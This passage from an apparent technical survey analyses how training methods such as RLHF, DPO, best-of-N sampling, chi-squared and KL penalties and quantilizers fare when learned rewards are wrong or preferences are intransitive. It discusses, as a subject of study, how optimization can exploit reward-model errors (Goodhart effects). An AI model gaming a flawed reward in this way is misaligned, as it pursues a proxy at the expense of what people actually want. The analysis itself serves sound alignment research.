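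Even this protection can disappear if the learned reward is unbounded. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies learned rewards with heavy tails, where the probability of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−at). It proves that, for such rewards, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average learned reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. These policies barely improve the true reward if it has a light tail.

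The proof picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of scoring above t to c/t. Since each such response scores more than t, the average learned reward rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) · log[ (c/t) / (original probability of a score above t) ].

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases. For example, suppose the original probability is 1/t³ and c is 10. When t is one million, the policy raises the probability from 10^−18 to 10^−5. It gains about 10 points of learned reward with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. When t is one billion, the same gain requires a divergence of less than a millionth of a nat. If the original probability were e^(−t), the gain would require a divergence close to 10 nats for any large t.

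A limit on KL divergence therefore gives no guarantee of protection against heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies can exploit these errors within the limit, but not that training finds them. They think that with a fixed penalty, the reward and the divergence would more likely grow together. Capping the learned reward rules out their construction, but a cap can do harm if the true reward is itself heavy-tailed, as it is for a stock-trading agent that should care about huge gains and losses.

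Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One, Starling 7B-alpha, gave approximately normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The highest-scoring sequence they found was only 1.9 points above average, and it was so improbable that producing it 1 percent of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats and raise the average score by about 0.02 points. This suggests that the errors have light tails too, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences.

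Limiting KL divergence gives meaningful protection against reward errors when those errors have light tails. If the errors on the reference policy's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation ε, then by a standard inequality, a policy with a divergence of K nats from the reference can raise the average error by at most ε√(2K). For 10 nats and ε = 0.05, this bound is about 0.22.

Even then, the true reward may not improve if the error depends on it. Kwa and colleagues prove that the true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens if the error has a light tail and is independent of an unbounded, light-tailed true reward. In practice the error probably does depend on the true reward. In their example, the true reward has a standard normal distribution, and the error is zero except where the true reward lies between −1 and 1, where it is normal with a standard deviation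 of 2. The highest learned rewards then come from mediocre responses with large errors, so selecting ever more strongly for learned reward eventually brings the average true reward back to zero, where it started.

### Best-of-N sampling and the chi-squared penalty

Best-of-N sampling involves no training of the policy. It draws N responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest learned reward. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that for rewards between 0 and 1 its regret is, up to a logarithmic factor, at most of order

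C/N + ε√N.

C is the density ratio of a good policy to the reference policy, averaged over the good policy's responses. The term C/N reflects the risk that none of the N samples is as good as that policy's responses. The term ε√N arises because best-of-N returns any given response at most N times as often as the reference policy does, so N acts as the density ratio in the bound for average errors.

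With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants and logarithms, this expression is about 1 for N = 10, falls to 0.19 near N = 160, and returns to about 1 for N = 10,000. Extra computation eventually makes the guarantee worse, and Huang and colleagues construct problems where the regret itself grows like ε√N. Similarly, in the judge example, best-of-N returns a bad output whenever the sample contains one, which happens 1 percent of the time with 10 samples, 10 percent with 100 and 63 percent with 1,000.

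In experiments by Monteiro Paes and colleagues on a summarization task and a safety task, best-of-N came close to the highest learned reward possible for each level of KL divergence, while two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, stayed well below it. These results don't show that best-of-N protects against errors in the learned reward, because a method that raises that reward efficiently also exploits its errors efficiently.

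Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee regret below ε√C/4, and that best-of-N can have higher regret than this even with the best choice of N. On some problems where C is small, the regret of best-of-N is at least of order ε^(2/3), which is about ten times ε when ε is 0.001. If the largest density ratio is moderate as well as the average one, best-of-N with a well-chosen N comes close to the bound.

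The chi-squared penalty does better than the KL penalty. It subtracts (β/2)(C_π − 1) from the learned reward, where C_π is the average density ratio of the policy π itself. The average error under π is at most ε√C_π, so penalizing C_π directly limits this bound. The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by (learned reward − λ)/β, or by zero if that is negative, where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. This factor grows linearly with the learned reward, whereas the KL factor grows exponentially.

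Combining the limit on the error with the fact that π̂ maximizes the penalized reward gives

regret ≤ ε√C + βC/2 + ε²/(2β).

Setting β to ε/√C makes the right side 2ε√C, which is 0.063 in the example with C = 10 and ε = 0.01. As with the pessimistic policy in the previous section, C here describes only the good policy that developers hope to match. In the judge example with β = 0.05, 1.1 percent of the outputs are bad, compared with 96 percent under a KL penalty with the same β, which corresponds to η = 20.

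Huang and colleagues apply this penalty without retraining the model, by accepting or rejecting sampled responses with suitable probabilities. Once there are enough samples for a given β, drawing more can't weaken the guarantee. On grade-school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased, while their method's accuracy did not decline. The best β depends on ε and C, which developers usually don't know. The factor √C also remains, so errors in the reward are still amplified.

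No choice of β lets a KL penalty achieve the same guarantee for every reward model with a small average error. *Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) nevertheless achieves regret of order ε√C with a method that approximates KL regularization. The method adds random noise to the scores before picking the best of N responses, mainly to protect the privacy of the people whose preferences trained the reward model. The theorem assumes normally distributed errors, which excludes rare, large errors like the judge's. The number of samples it requires also grows exponentially as the noise shrinks.

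### Can several reward models correct one another?

Monteiro Paes and colleagues analyze training on the average of n reward models from independent training runs. If the errors cancel on average for every response, the loss from using learned rewards shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so 100 models cut it to about a tenth. Misspecification breaks this assumption because, if the reward class contains nothing close to the truth, every run is likely to make similar errors, which averaging preserves. The theorem supports using ensembles to reduce errors caused by randomness in training, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave systematic errors to future work.

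Ensembles can also make training pessimistic. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) trains several policies with a variant of DPO on separate parts of the data. It combines them by giving each response the lowest probability any of them assigns it, after an adjustment for scale, so a response is likely only if every policy supports it. The method improved on DPO for models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. Its guarantee needs only the same limited coverage as the guarantee for the chi-squared penalty. However, the theorem covers only the tabular case, where the policy class has a separate probability for every response to every prompt and can therefore represent the optimal policy. In a smaller class, all the policies might favour the same bad response, and taking the lowest probability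 wouldn't remove it.

### Quantilizers limit harm under any reward error

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a limit on optimization that doesn't depend on the accuracy of the learned reward. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her method, the quantilizer. It starts with a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a person would likely take. It ranks these actions by estimated utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities.

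A quantilizer takes any action at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. The expected value of any nonnegative measure of harm is therefore at most 1/q times its expected value under the base distribution. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm is and the estimated utility is completely wrong. If one in a million actions drawn from the base distribution causes a disaster, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one with probability at most 1 in 10,000. It reaches that limit when all the disastrous actions rank in the top 1 percent by estimated utility.

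The other methods limit harm in the same way if they limit how much more often the policy can produce any response. The table gives this factor for each method. Every row except the last assumes learned rewards between 0 and 1.

| Method | Largest possible increase in a response's probability | Setting for a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | 1/q | q = 0.01 |
| Best-of-N | N | N = 100 |
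| Chi-squared penalty | 1 + 1/β | β ≈ 0.01 |
| KL penalty | e^η | η ≈ 4.6 |
| Limit on KL divergence, unbounded rewards | No limit | None |

MIRI reports that quantilizers achieve the highest expected utility, as estimated by the agent, of any method that keeps every possible cost within 1/q times its base level.

The protection a quantilizer offers depends on its base distribution. If 1 percent of base actions are disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cause a disaster every time. Risk also accumulates over repeated decisions. If each decision carries the maximum risk of 1 in 10,000, the probability of at least one disaster in 10,000 independent decisions is 63 percent, compared with 1 percent for the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that it's unclear how to choose q, since stronger optimization can seem to improve performance until it suddenly fails. It also notes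 that a quantilizer has no special reason to build successors that are quantilizers too.

A limit on harm doesn't guarantee any benefit. If the estimated utility is unrelated to the true utility, the top 1 percent of actions may be no better than the rest. A quantilizer can also lose benefits that the base actions provide. If the base actions prevent some accident 99 percent of the time, they fail 1 percent of the time, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could fail every time without violating that limit.

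Guaranteeing that limited optimization helps requires an assumption about how common high rewards are. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers an agent that sees false rewards in some states of its environment. The agent picks a state at random from those whose observed reward is at least δ and stays there. Suppose that a fraction x of all states are corrupt and that, for every δ, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states qualify. At worst, every corrupt state qualifies and has a true reward of 0, so the average true reward is at least δ(1 − x/(1 − δ)). Setting δ to 1 − √x limits the regret to 1 − (1 − √x)², which is about 0.06 when 0.1 percent of states are corrupt. If high rewards were much rarer than assumed, most of the qualifying states could be corrupt.

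Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a more general result about the benefits of limiting optimization. In their model, a very capable agent that fully optimizes a fixed learned reward does worse than one acting without any information, unless the learned reward contains an enormous amount of information about the true one. But if some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others, then with even a little information there is a learned reward and a strength of KL-limited optimization that together beat the uninformed policy. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. The theorem doesn't show that a developer's learned reward is such a reward, or how to find the right strength.

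## What do RLHF and DPO return when their model classes are too small?

The guarantees for limited optimization assumed a fixed learned reward and mostly allowed the trained policy to be any policy. But a policy class can leave out the best policy, just as a reward class can leave out the true reward. Suppose people choose between responses as the Bradley-Terry model predicts for some true reward, and the only problem is that the learner's classes are too small. (Preferences that fit no reward function are a separate problem.) RLHF and DPO then fail in different ways, and DPO can return a policy worse than the one it started from, even with unlimited data.

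### Four combinations of classes

Shi and colleagues compare RLHF and DPO with unlimited preference data and perfect optimization, so any loss comes only from the model classes. They measure performance by J, the average true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class too small |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the optimal policy | Both methods find the optimal policy | DPO finds the optimal policy, RLHF can do worse |
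| Policy class too small | RLHF finds the best policy in the class, DPO can do worse | Either can win, and they tie if the classes match |

In RLHF, the reward class has to fit the comparisons, while the policy class only has to contain a policy that scores well. If the reward class contains the true reward, RLHF learns it given unlimited data and then picks the best policy in the policy class, however small that class is.

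DPO uses a single policy class to represent both the policy and the reward, and picks the policy whose implicit reward best fits the comparisons. If the class contains the optimal policy, that policy's implicit reward fits them perfectly, and there is no separate reward model that could be wrong. Otherwise, the best-fitting policy may not be the one with the highest true reward.

A construction from the paper's proofs shows how RLHF and DPO differ. Responses 1 and 2 have a true reward of 12, response 3 has a reward of 0, β is 1, and the reference policy picks each response a third of the time. The policy class has one parameter, x, between −4 and 4, and its probabilities are proportional to e^(x/2), e^(−x/2) and 1, so it can favour response 1 or response 2 but not both. RLHF moves x to one end of the range, where response 3 appears only 12 percent of the time, and the average true reward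 rises from 8 to about 10.6. DPO stays at the reference policy, x = 0, because people's choices of 1 over 3 push x up as hard as their choices of 2 over 3 push it down, and their even split between 1 and 2 favours zero.

Now suppose the policy class contains every policy, but the reward class contains only functions that score response 3 halfway between the other two. By the same symmetry, the best-fitting reward function gives all three responses the same score. Every policy then has the same expected reward, so RLHF returns the reference policy, while DPO finds the optimal one.

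Online DPO collects new comparisons during training between responses the current policy generates. Shi and colleagues show that, with a suitable rule for sampling the pairs, online DPO's training gradient approximates the gradient of J. The approximation gets worse when rewards differ widely or the policy fits them poorly. In the first example, where only the policy class is too small, online DPO with this rule also stays at x = 0.

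Online DPO can do better than RLHF and ordinary DPO when both classes are too small. If the reward class consists of exactly the implicit rewards of the policy class, RLHF and ordinary DPO fit the same function and return the same policy. With that restriction and true rewards of 24, 12 and 0, both reach x ≈ 1.5, for an average true reward of about 15.8. Online DPO reaches x = 4, for an average of about 21. As its policy produces response 2 less often, fewer of the new comparisons are between responses 2 and 3, which were keeping x low.

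When one class contains the other, either method can produce the better policy, and the reward that fits the data better can lead to the worse policy. In another construction, the true rewards of responses 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 1 and 0, and RLHF's reward class contains a single function, which ranks response 1 first and wrongly ranks response 2 last. This function fits the comparisons less well than the constant reward that DPO finds. RLHF still reaches a J of 0.73, compared with 0.67 for DPO, because optimizing the wrong reward happens to take probability away from response 3.

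Shi and colleagues derive a measure of reward quality that does track J. When the policy class can express every learned reward, improving J amounts to reducing the squared error in reward differences between pairs of responses sampled from the resulting policy. Maximum likelihood instead weights pairs by how often they occur in the data and gives less weight to pairs where the predicted choice is nearly certain.

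### What the experiments found

Shi and colleagues ran their experiments on GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, with an existing harmlessness reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. They weakened the policy class by freezing the first half of the network's blocks, and the reward class by training only the last block and the output layer. RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was weak. Online DPO did better when only the reward model was weak and also when both were, which they attribute to the reward model being the weaker of the two. When neither was weak, RLHF's advantage grew with the scale of the rewards, as the theory predicts.

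These results support the predictions, but they come from a small model with three runs per setting. The comparison with a weak reward model also gives online DPO an advantage, because online DPO received true-reward labels for every new pair of responses, while the weak reward model learned from a fixed dataset. Getting such labels from human annotators would be expensive.

A policy class is probably too small more often than a reward class of the same size. A reward model only scores finished responses, but a language model writes one token at a time. To give each token its optimal probability, the language model must multiply the token's reference probability by e^(q/β) and rescale, where q is a kind of average of the final reward over all the ways the reference policy might continue. The policy therefore has to learn both the reward and what the reference policy would write next. Shi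 and colleagues suggest this is why developers can get acceptable results with a small reward model, while the policy model can't be too small.

DPO can also provably need more data than reward learning when both model classes are adequate. In a task with two-token responses where only k of d features matter for the first token, DPO's squared error shrinks like d/n with n comparisons, while a reward model's can shrink like k·log(d)/n. Achieving the faster rate requires a search over subsets of features, which is impractical when d is large. The bound for a practical method is √(k·log(d)/n), which is no better than d/n at the sample sizes where the lower bound for DPO applies.

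### DPO as a weighted projection

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, describe geometrically what DPO finds. They treat a reward function as a point in a space with one coordinate for every response to every prompt. A policy with d adjustable parameters can express only the implicit rewards on a surface of at most d dimensions, and the full space has vastly more. DPO projects the true reward onto this surface by minimizing

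Σ n(a, b) · D( true probability that a beats b ‖ predicted probability ),

where the sum covers all pairs of responses, D is the KL divergence and n(a, b) is the number of times people compared a with b. If the true reward lies on the surface, every term can be zero and the counts don't matter. If it lies elsewhere, the counts determine which pairs DPO gets right at the expense of others.

The paper's main example has three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a policy with probabilities proportional to

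(e^θ, e^(−θ), 1).

Training starts at θ = 0, where each response has probability ⅓ and the average reward is 1. Response 2 is the best, so θ should go down. Up to an additive constant, the policy's implicit rewards are (v, −v, 0), where v = βθ. A different v fits each pair of responses best.

| Pair | True reward difference | Implicit reward difference | v that fits this pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minus 3 | 1 | v | 1 |
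| 1 minus 2 | −1 | 2v | −½ |
| 2 minus 3 | 2 | −v | −2 |

If comparisons of responses 1 and 3 dominate the data, DPO sets v close to 1, so θ is about 1/β. It makes the best response less likely and the second-best more likely. The average true reward is

(e^θ + 2e^(−θ)) / (1 + e^θ + e^(−θ)) ≈ 1 − θ/3,

so it falls by about 1/(3β). With β = 10, it drops from 1 to about 0.97.

RLHF, if it has learned the true reward, moves the other way. For small θ the KL divergence from the uniform policy is about θ²/3, so

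J ≈ 1 − θ/3 − βθ²/3.

This is largest at θ = −1/(2β), where the average reward is higher than at the start by about 1/(6β).

If people compare each pair equally often, DPO does much better. Replacing each divergence by the squared error in the reward difference gives the sum (v − 1)² + (2v + 1)² + (v + 2)², which is smallest at v = −½, the value RLHF returns. The actual DPO loss is smallest at about −0.43, because the logistic curve isn't a straight line. Gopalan and colleagues report that, in numerical tests with β = 1, DPO raises the average reward to 1.17 when each pair is compared ten times. When responses 1 and 3 are compared 50 times and each other pair five times, DPO lowers the average to 0.895.

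Equal counts work here because the reference policy is uniform. In the least-squares approximation for large β, the counts that reproduce RLHF's answer are those that result from drawing both responses from the reference policy. Suppose training starts at θ = 2, where the policy gives response 1 with probability 0.87, response 3 with probability 0.12 and response 2 with probability below 0.02. With equal counts and β = 1, DPO still lowers θ by about 0.43, whereas RLHF would raise it. Lowering θ reduces the average reward from 0.90 to 0.87, because most of the probability that response 1 loses goes to response 3.

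More data or a better optimizer would not prevent these failures, since the calculations already assume unlimited data and perfect optimization. Coverage in the sense used so far doesn't prevent them either. The example with the uniform start fails even though no policy can produce any response more than three times as often as the reference policy does.

### How much damage can a small misspecification do?

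The misspecification in that example is large, since even the nearest implicit reward is off by 0.75 on some response. For small errors, the bounds in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) look reassuring. They cover policies that correspond to rewards linear in known features. If the true reward isn't linear, RLHF's bound grows by 2ε, where ε is the error of the linear approximation. DPO's bound grows by the smaller of 2ε and a multiple of β times the KL divergence between the best policy in the class and the optimal one.

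Neither of these terms depends on which pairs people compared, so they can hold only if training finds a good approximation whenever the class contains one. Training may not find it. Suppose the policy's probabilities are instead proportional to e^θ, e^(−20θ) and 1, and the starting policy is uniform. The implicit rewards are then v, −20v and 0, where v = βθ. If the true rewards are 0, 1 and −0.05, setting v to −0.05 brings every implicit reward within 0.05 of the truth. But if people compare only responses 1 and 3, DPO sets v to 0.05 to match their true difference, which makes the implicit reward of response 2 equal to −1 instead of 1. With β = 0.1, the trained policy almost never gives response 2 and earns an average true reward of about −0.02, although the class contains a policy that earns nearly 1. RLHF with a matching reward class returns the same policy.

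This amplification becomes a collapse if nothing limits the features. Changing the 20 to 2,000 and the 0.05 to 0.0005 leaves the loss almost unchanged.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues repair DPO by working out which parts of the reward affect RLHF. When β is large, the trained policy stays close to the reference policy, and RLHF takes a single step in the direction that raises the average reward most for a given KL divergence. Many reward functions lead to the same step. In the main example, small changes to θ around zero hardly affect the probability of response 3, so the step depends only on the difference between the rewards of responses 1 and 2.

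AuxDPO adds an offset to each implicit reward and allows only offsets that leave RLHF's step unchanged. In the example, the implicit rewards become (v + s, −v + s, 0), and v = −½ with s = 3/2 matches the true rewards 1, 2 and 0 exactly. Because the fit can now match every pair at once, the comparison counts no longer affect the result, as long as the comparisons connect all three responses. The policy is set using v, which gives θ = −1/(2β), and s is discarded.

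The theorem shows that AuxDPO's solution approaches RLHF's as β grows, but at moderate β the two can be far apart. With β = 1, AuxDPO gives θ = −0.5 and an average reward of 1.20, while maximizing J exactly gives θ ≈ −1 and an average reward of about 1.42.

For a language model, AuxDPO gives every response in the dataset its own offset and uses the reference model's gradients to constrain the offsets so that they wouldn't change RLHF's step. A model with billions of parameters has far more parameters than the dataset has responses, so the gradients of different responses are usually linearly independent. When they are, only all-zero offsets satisfy the constraint exactly, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues instead apply the constraint as a penalty within each batch and keep the offsets from vanishing. Their experiments on these models therefore test a looser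 method than the one in the theorem.

AuxDPO, the looser method, beat DPO in tests of whether a model gives the better of two responses a higher probability. It did so in all twelve combinations of three models, two benchmarks and two kinds of training data. In another test, Llama 3.1 8B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with ten options per question. Its accuracy was 25 percent before this training. Training on general preference data raised it to 27 percent with DPO and 39 percent with AuxDPO. Training on questions from the exam itself raised it to 47 percent with DPO and 52 percent with AuxDPO.

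AuxDPO also had a clear advantage when only the last layer or a small adapter was trainable, which fits the explanation that a small policy class makes DPO perform worse. But the experiments did not include two-stage RLHF, so they don't show how close AuxDPO comes to the policy it is meant to reproduce.

### What survives for RLHF

Gopalan and colleagues contrast DPO's losses with two-stage RLHF, where the average reward can't fall below its starting value if the first stage learns the true reward accurately. The reason is simple, and it applies at any β. Training starts from the reference policy, so the policy class contains it, and its KL penalty is zero. The policy π̂ that maximizes J over the class must do at least as well, which means

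average reward of π̂ ≥ average reward of the reference policy + β · KL(π̂ ‖ reference policy).

The policy class can be as small as developers like. The optimizer only needs to find a policy in it whose J is at least as high as the starting policy's, even if it isn't the best one in the class.

If the learned reward has an error e, the same argument gives

change in true reward ≥ β · KL(π̂ ‖ reference policy) − (average of e under π̂ − average of e under the reference policy).

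If the error of the reward function that training returns never exceeds ζ, the true reward can fall by at most 2ζ from its starting value, so the guarantee degrades gracefully. Here ζ measures the error of that learned function, not the distance from the true reward to the model class.

For large β, RLHF can improve the policy without an accurate reward model. In the main example, it does so whenever the reward model scores response 2 above response 1, regardless of the score for response 3. If the reward class is too small, the reward model can get even this ranking wrong. For example, if the class contains only functions of the form (v, −v, 0), fitting the reward model leads to the same projection problem as DPO. When comparisons of responses 1 and 3 dominate, the reward model scores response 1 above response 2, and RLHF makes the same harmful update as DPO.

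## What survives when no single reward explains people's preferences?

In the examples so far, a true reward existed, but the learner's classes were too small to represent it or the policy it leads to. A larger model would have solved that problem, but it can't help if no reward function fits the preferences. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer response 1 to response 2, 70 percent prefer 2 to 3, and 70 percent prefer 3 to 1. Whichever response a reward function ranks first, 70 percent of people prefer some other response to it.

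Without a true reward, regret as defined at the start has no meaning, so guarantees must be stated in other terms. Some theorems concern how well a method predicts people's choices. Others concern how well it serves the average member of a population, or whether people would prefer another policy to the one it returns.

### How far are preferences from any reward?

If a share p of people prefer A to B, the log-odds of that preference are ln(p/(1 − p)). Under the Bradley-Terry model they equal r(A) − r(B). Going around any three responses, these differences cancel:

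(r(1) − r(2)) + (r(2) − r(3)) + (r(3) − r(1)) = 0.

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how far real preferences depart from this rule by the sum of the three log-odds, called the curl. In the 70 percent cycle each term is 0.847, so the curl is about 2.54. If the curl is zero for every set of three responses, some reward function fits the preferences. One such function gives one response a score of zero and every other response its log-odds against that one.

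Preferences can have curl without being cyclic. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer 1 to 2, 70 percent prefer 2 to 3, and 70 percent prefer 1 to 3. The order is consistent, but the Bradley-Terry model would require 84 percent to prefer 1 to 3, and the curl is 0.85.

The triangle-curl, I, is the average squared curl of three responses drawn independently from the data distribution for the same prompt. If the three responses in the cycle are equally common, three draws all differ 2/9 of the time. The curl is zero when any draws match, so I = 2/9 × 2.54², or about 1.44.

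Wills and colleagues use I to bound the excess risk, which is the average logistic loss of a reward model minus the lowest loss of any predictor, including predictors that treat every pair separately. If the reward class contains every function, the upper bound on the lowest excess risk is I/24. If all true and predicted probabilities also stay between δ and 1 − δ, then

δ²I/6 ≤ lowest excess risk ≤ I/24.

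The upper bound comes from scoring each response by its average log-odds against a random alternative. These scores are the best least-squares approximation to the log-odds, with a squared error of exactly I/3. The second derivative of the logistic loss is at most 1/4, so the excess risk is at most an eighth of the squared error.

In the cycle, nothing distinguishes the three responses, so the best-fitting reward function gives them the same score and predicts 50 percent for every pair. Its excess risk is 0.055, which lies between the lower bound of about 0.02 (with δ close to 0.3) and the upper bound of 0.060. A limited reward class adds a second term to the upper bound, equal to an eighth of the squared distance from the class to the best scores. Wills and colleagues prove that this term shrinks as a neural network grows, provided the best scores vary smoothly, but the curl term stays the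 same.

A calibration inequality turns excess risk into ranking accuracy, the share of human choices that the scores predict correctly, with half credit for ties:

best possible accuracy − accuracy of the scores ≤ √(2 × excess risk).

Together with the upper bound, this means that an unrestricted reward model with unlimited data falls short by at most √(I/12), or 0.29 times the root-mean-square curl. With a typical curl of 0.1, the shortfall is at most 3 percentage points. By this measure, the maximum loss from fitting a reward to preferences that no single reward explains grows only in proportion to the curl.

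In the 70 percent cycle, the loss is much larger. A predictor that treats each pair separately is right 70 percent of the time when the two responses differ. A ranking can agree with the majority on at most two of the three pairs, so its accuracy is at most (70 + 70 + 30)/3, or 56.7 percent. The fitted reward model gives all three responses the same score, so it can only guess and is right 50 percent of the time.

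For DPO, even high ranking accuracy means only that training usually raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one, and both probabilities may have fallen. Ranking accuracy is also an average over the training pairs, so it doesn't limit errors on the rare responses that optimization favors.

### What does a reward model learn from such data?

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that fitting a Bradley-Terry model to preferences that no single reward explains gives the same kind of weighted projection as DPO with a small policy class. How often people compare each pair therefore affects the fitted reward, even if the reward class contains every function.

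Suppose that people in the cycle compare response 1 with 2, and 2 with 3, ten times as often as 3 with 1. The best fit then ranks response 1 first and response 3 last. It predicts that 78 percent of people prefer 1 to 3, but only 30 percent do. If people rarely compare a different pair instead, a different response ranks first. RLHF with a weak KL penalty would then produce the top-ranked response almost every time, so the choice of which pairs to show people would determine the model's behaviour.

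When no reward fits people's preferences exactly, more data brings the learned reward closer to the best-fitting one but doesn't remove the error in its predictions. Pukdee and colleagues altered a set of synthetic Bradley-Terry preferences so that no reward fitted them exactly but the best-fitting reward stayed the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the learned reward approached that reward with both sets of preferences. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points with the original preferences, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 with the altered ones.

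The Bradley-Terry model is correct if the winning and losing responses to a prompt are drawn independently from two distributions. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability as a winner to its probability as a loser. Developers can meet this condition by generating good and bad responses separately, but independence usually fails if they make the good response by editing the bad one. The resulting reward describes the two generators, and whether it also describes what people want depends on how well developers chose them.

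The bounds in Mohri and Zhong's *Mind the Gap* (2026) compare a scoring function with the best one in its class. They hold whether or not a reward fits the preferences, but they include a gap term. For a given loss, the gap is the lowest average loss that one function in the class can achieve over all pairs, minus the lowest average achievable when each pair can have its own function from the class. Counting only pairs of different responses, the cycle has a logistic gap of 0.693 − 0.611, or 0.082. The cycle is a counterexample to Mohri and Zhong's statement that the gap vanishes for the class of all scoring functions, because even in that class each function gives a response only one score. They acknowledge elsewhere that no scoring function can represent cyclic preferences.

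Their main result concerns pairs of responses that every function in a class scores almost equally. On such a pair, a function can come close to the lowest logistic loss in its class and still rank the two responses wrongly, so the class has no useful guarantee of ranking accuracy. The calibration inequality still holds because it compares the loss with that of the best possible predictor, not the best in the class. By that standard, scoring two responses almost equally when everyone prefers the same one gives a large excess risk.

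A guarantee returns if every function in the model class scores any two responses at least a margin m apart. Ranking error is then at most the logistic error divided by βm, with gap terms on both sides. A continuous network can't meet this condition if its preference switches from one response to the other as the prompt varies, so Mohri and Zhong build the margin into the loss instead and make it larger for more dissimilar responses. With Llama 3 8B, this change raised DPO's ranking accuracy from 77 to 79 percent on clearly different pairs and from 59 to 70 percent on the most ambiguous fifth of pairs. The new loss still can't resolve a preference cycle, since symmetry makes equal scores the best fit if the three responses are equally dissimilar.

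### Does the slightest violation make learning far more expensive?

*The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis (Guo, 2026), makes a more pessimistic claim about how many comparisons it takes to rank n responses. Let γ be the largest difference between a true choice probability and the one the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model predicts, and let Δ be the smallest reward difference between any two responses. According to the thesis, the ranking takes on the order of n·log(n)/Δ² comparisons if γ is zero, but at least on the order of n²/γ² if γ is positive, however small.

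The second formula can't be right for very small violations, because it grows without limit as γ shrinks. A violation of size γ changes the probability of each answer by at most γ, so after N comparisons it changes a method's probability of success by at most Nγ. In Guo's simulation with 100 responses, 1,847 comparisons were enough when there was no violation. If γ were 0.00001, the probability of success after the same number of comparisons would fall by at most about 1.8 percentage points, but the formula gives about 10^14 comparisons, ignoring constants.

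Guo adds that the jump occurs only in the limit of infinitely many responses. With finitely many responses, n, the change happens around a threshold proportional to Δ/n. In the simulations, raising γ from 0 to 0.01 increased the number of comparisons 8.3-fold with 100 responses and 20-fold with 500, but Guo acknowledges that measurements at a positive γ can't show a jump at zero.

Growth in proportion to n² is more plausible. If people's choices can depart from the model in any pattern, comparisons of other pairs may reveal nothing about A and B, so a learner has to sample every pair. A set of 100 responses has 4,950 pairs, and a set of 500 has 124,750. Guo's lower bound also assumes the pairs are chosen at random, and the thesis notes that a learner that picks its own pairs may restore n·log(n) growth.

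The thesis also argues that violations hurt DPO more than RLHF, with a loss of order γ for DPO and γ² for RLHF. The violation alone can't cause this difference, because with unrestricted classes both methods return the same policy. Guo's theorem assumes that the reward class contains a function very close to the best reward, but that doesn't ensure training finds that function.

### When everyone has a reward but the population has none

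Preferences can lack a reward simply because people disagree. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study a population in which each person follows a Bradley-Terry model with their own utilities between 0 and 1. A person with utilities u prefers A to B with probability

σ(β · (u(A) − u(B))).

Here β is the strength of people's preferences, not the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. With β = 4.6, someone who values A at 1 and B at 0 chooses B one time in a hundred.

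Pooling such people's choices can produce a cycle. Suppose a third of them assign utilities of 1, ½ and 0 to responses 1, 2 and 3 respectively, another third assign them to 2, 3 and 1, and the rest to 3, 1 and 2. With β = 4.6, the group prefers 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1, each in 61 percent of comparisons, although every individual has a consistent ranking.

The target is now average utility across the population. With unlimited data, a method's distortion is the highest average utility any allowed policy achieves divided by the average utility of the policy the method returns, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means the method might achieve only half of the achievable average utility.

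Some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose β is 4.6 and 2.3 percent of people value response a at 1 and everything else at 0. The others value a at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The minority's strong preference for a and the majority's weak preference against it balance exactly, so every comparison comes out 50–50. If each person makes only one comparison, the data contain no clue to which response is a. With many responses, any method will almost certainly choose a different one, with an average utility of 0.0098 instead of 0.023. The ratio is 2.34, and in general it approaches

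(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about β/2 when β is large. Here the curve σ is known, and disagreement alone hides the answer.

In this example the method loses only 0.013 in absolute terms because all the average utilities are low, but the same construction can cause a large absolute loss. If 40 percent of people value only response a, at 1, and the rest value every response except a at 0.35, comparisons are again 50–50, even though a has an average utility of 0.40 and every other response has 0.21.

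If each person makes several comparisons, a method might detect the minority from patterns in individual answers. Gölz and colleagues extend the lower bound to this case only for methods that rarely choose a response that loses to every other response. Most reasonable voting rules have this property.

### Why RLHF can do much worse than necessary

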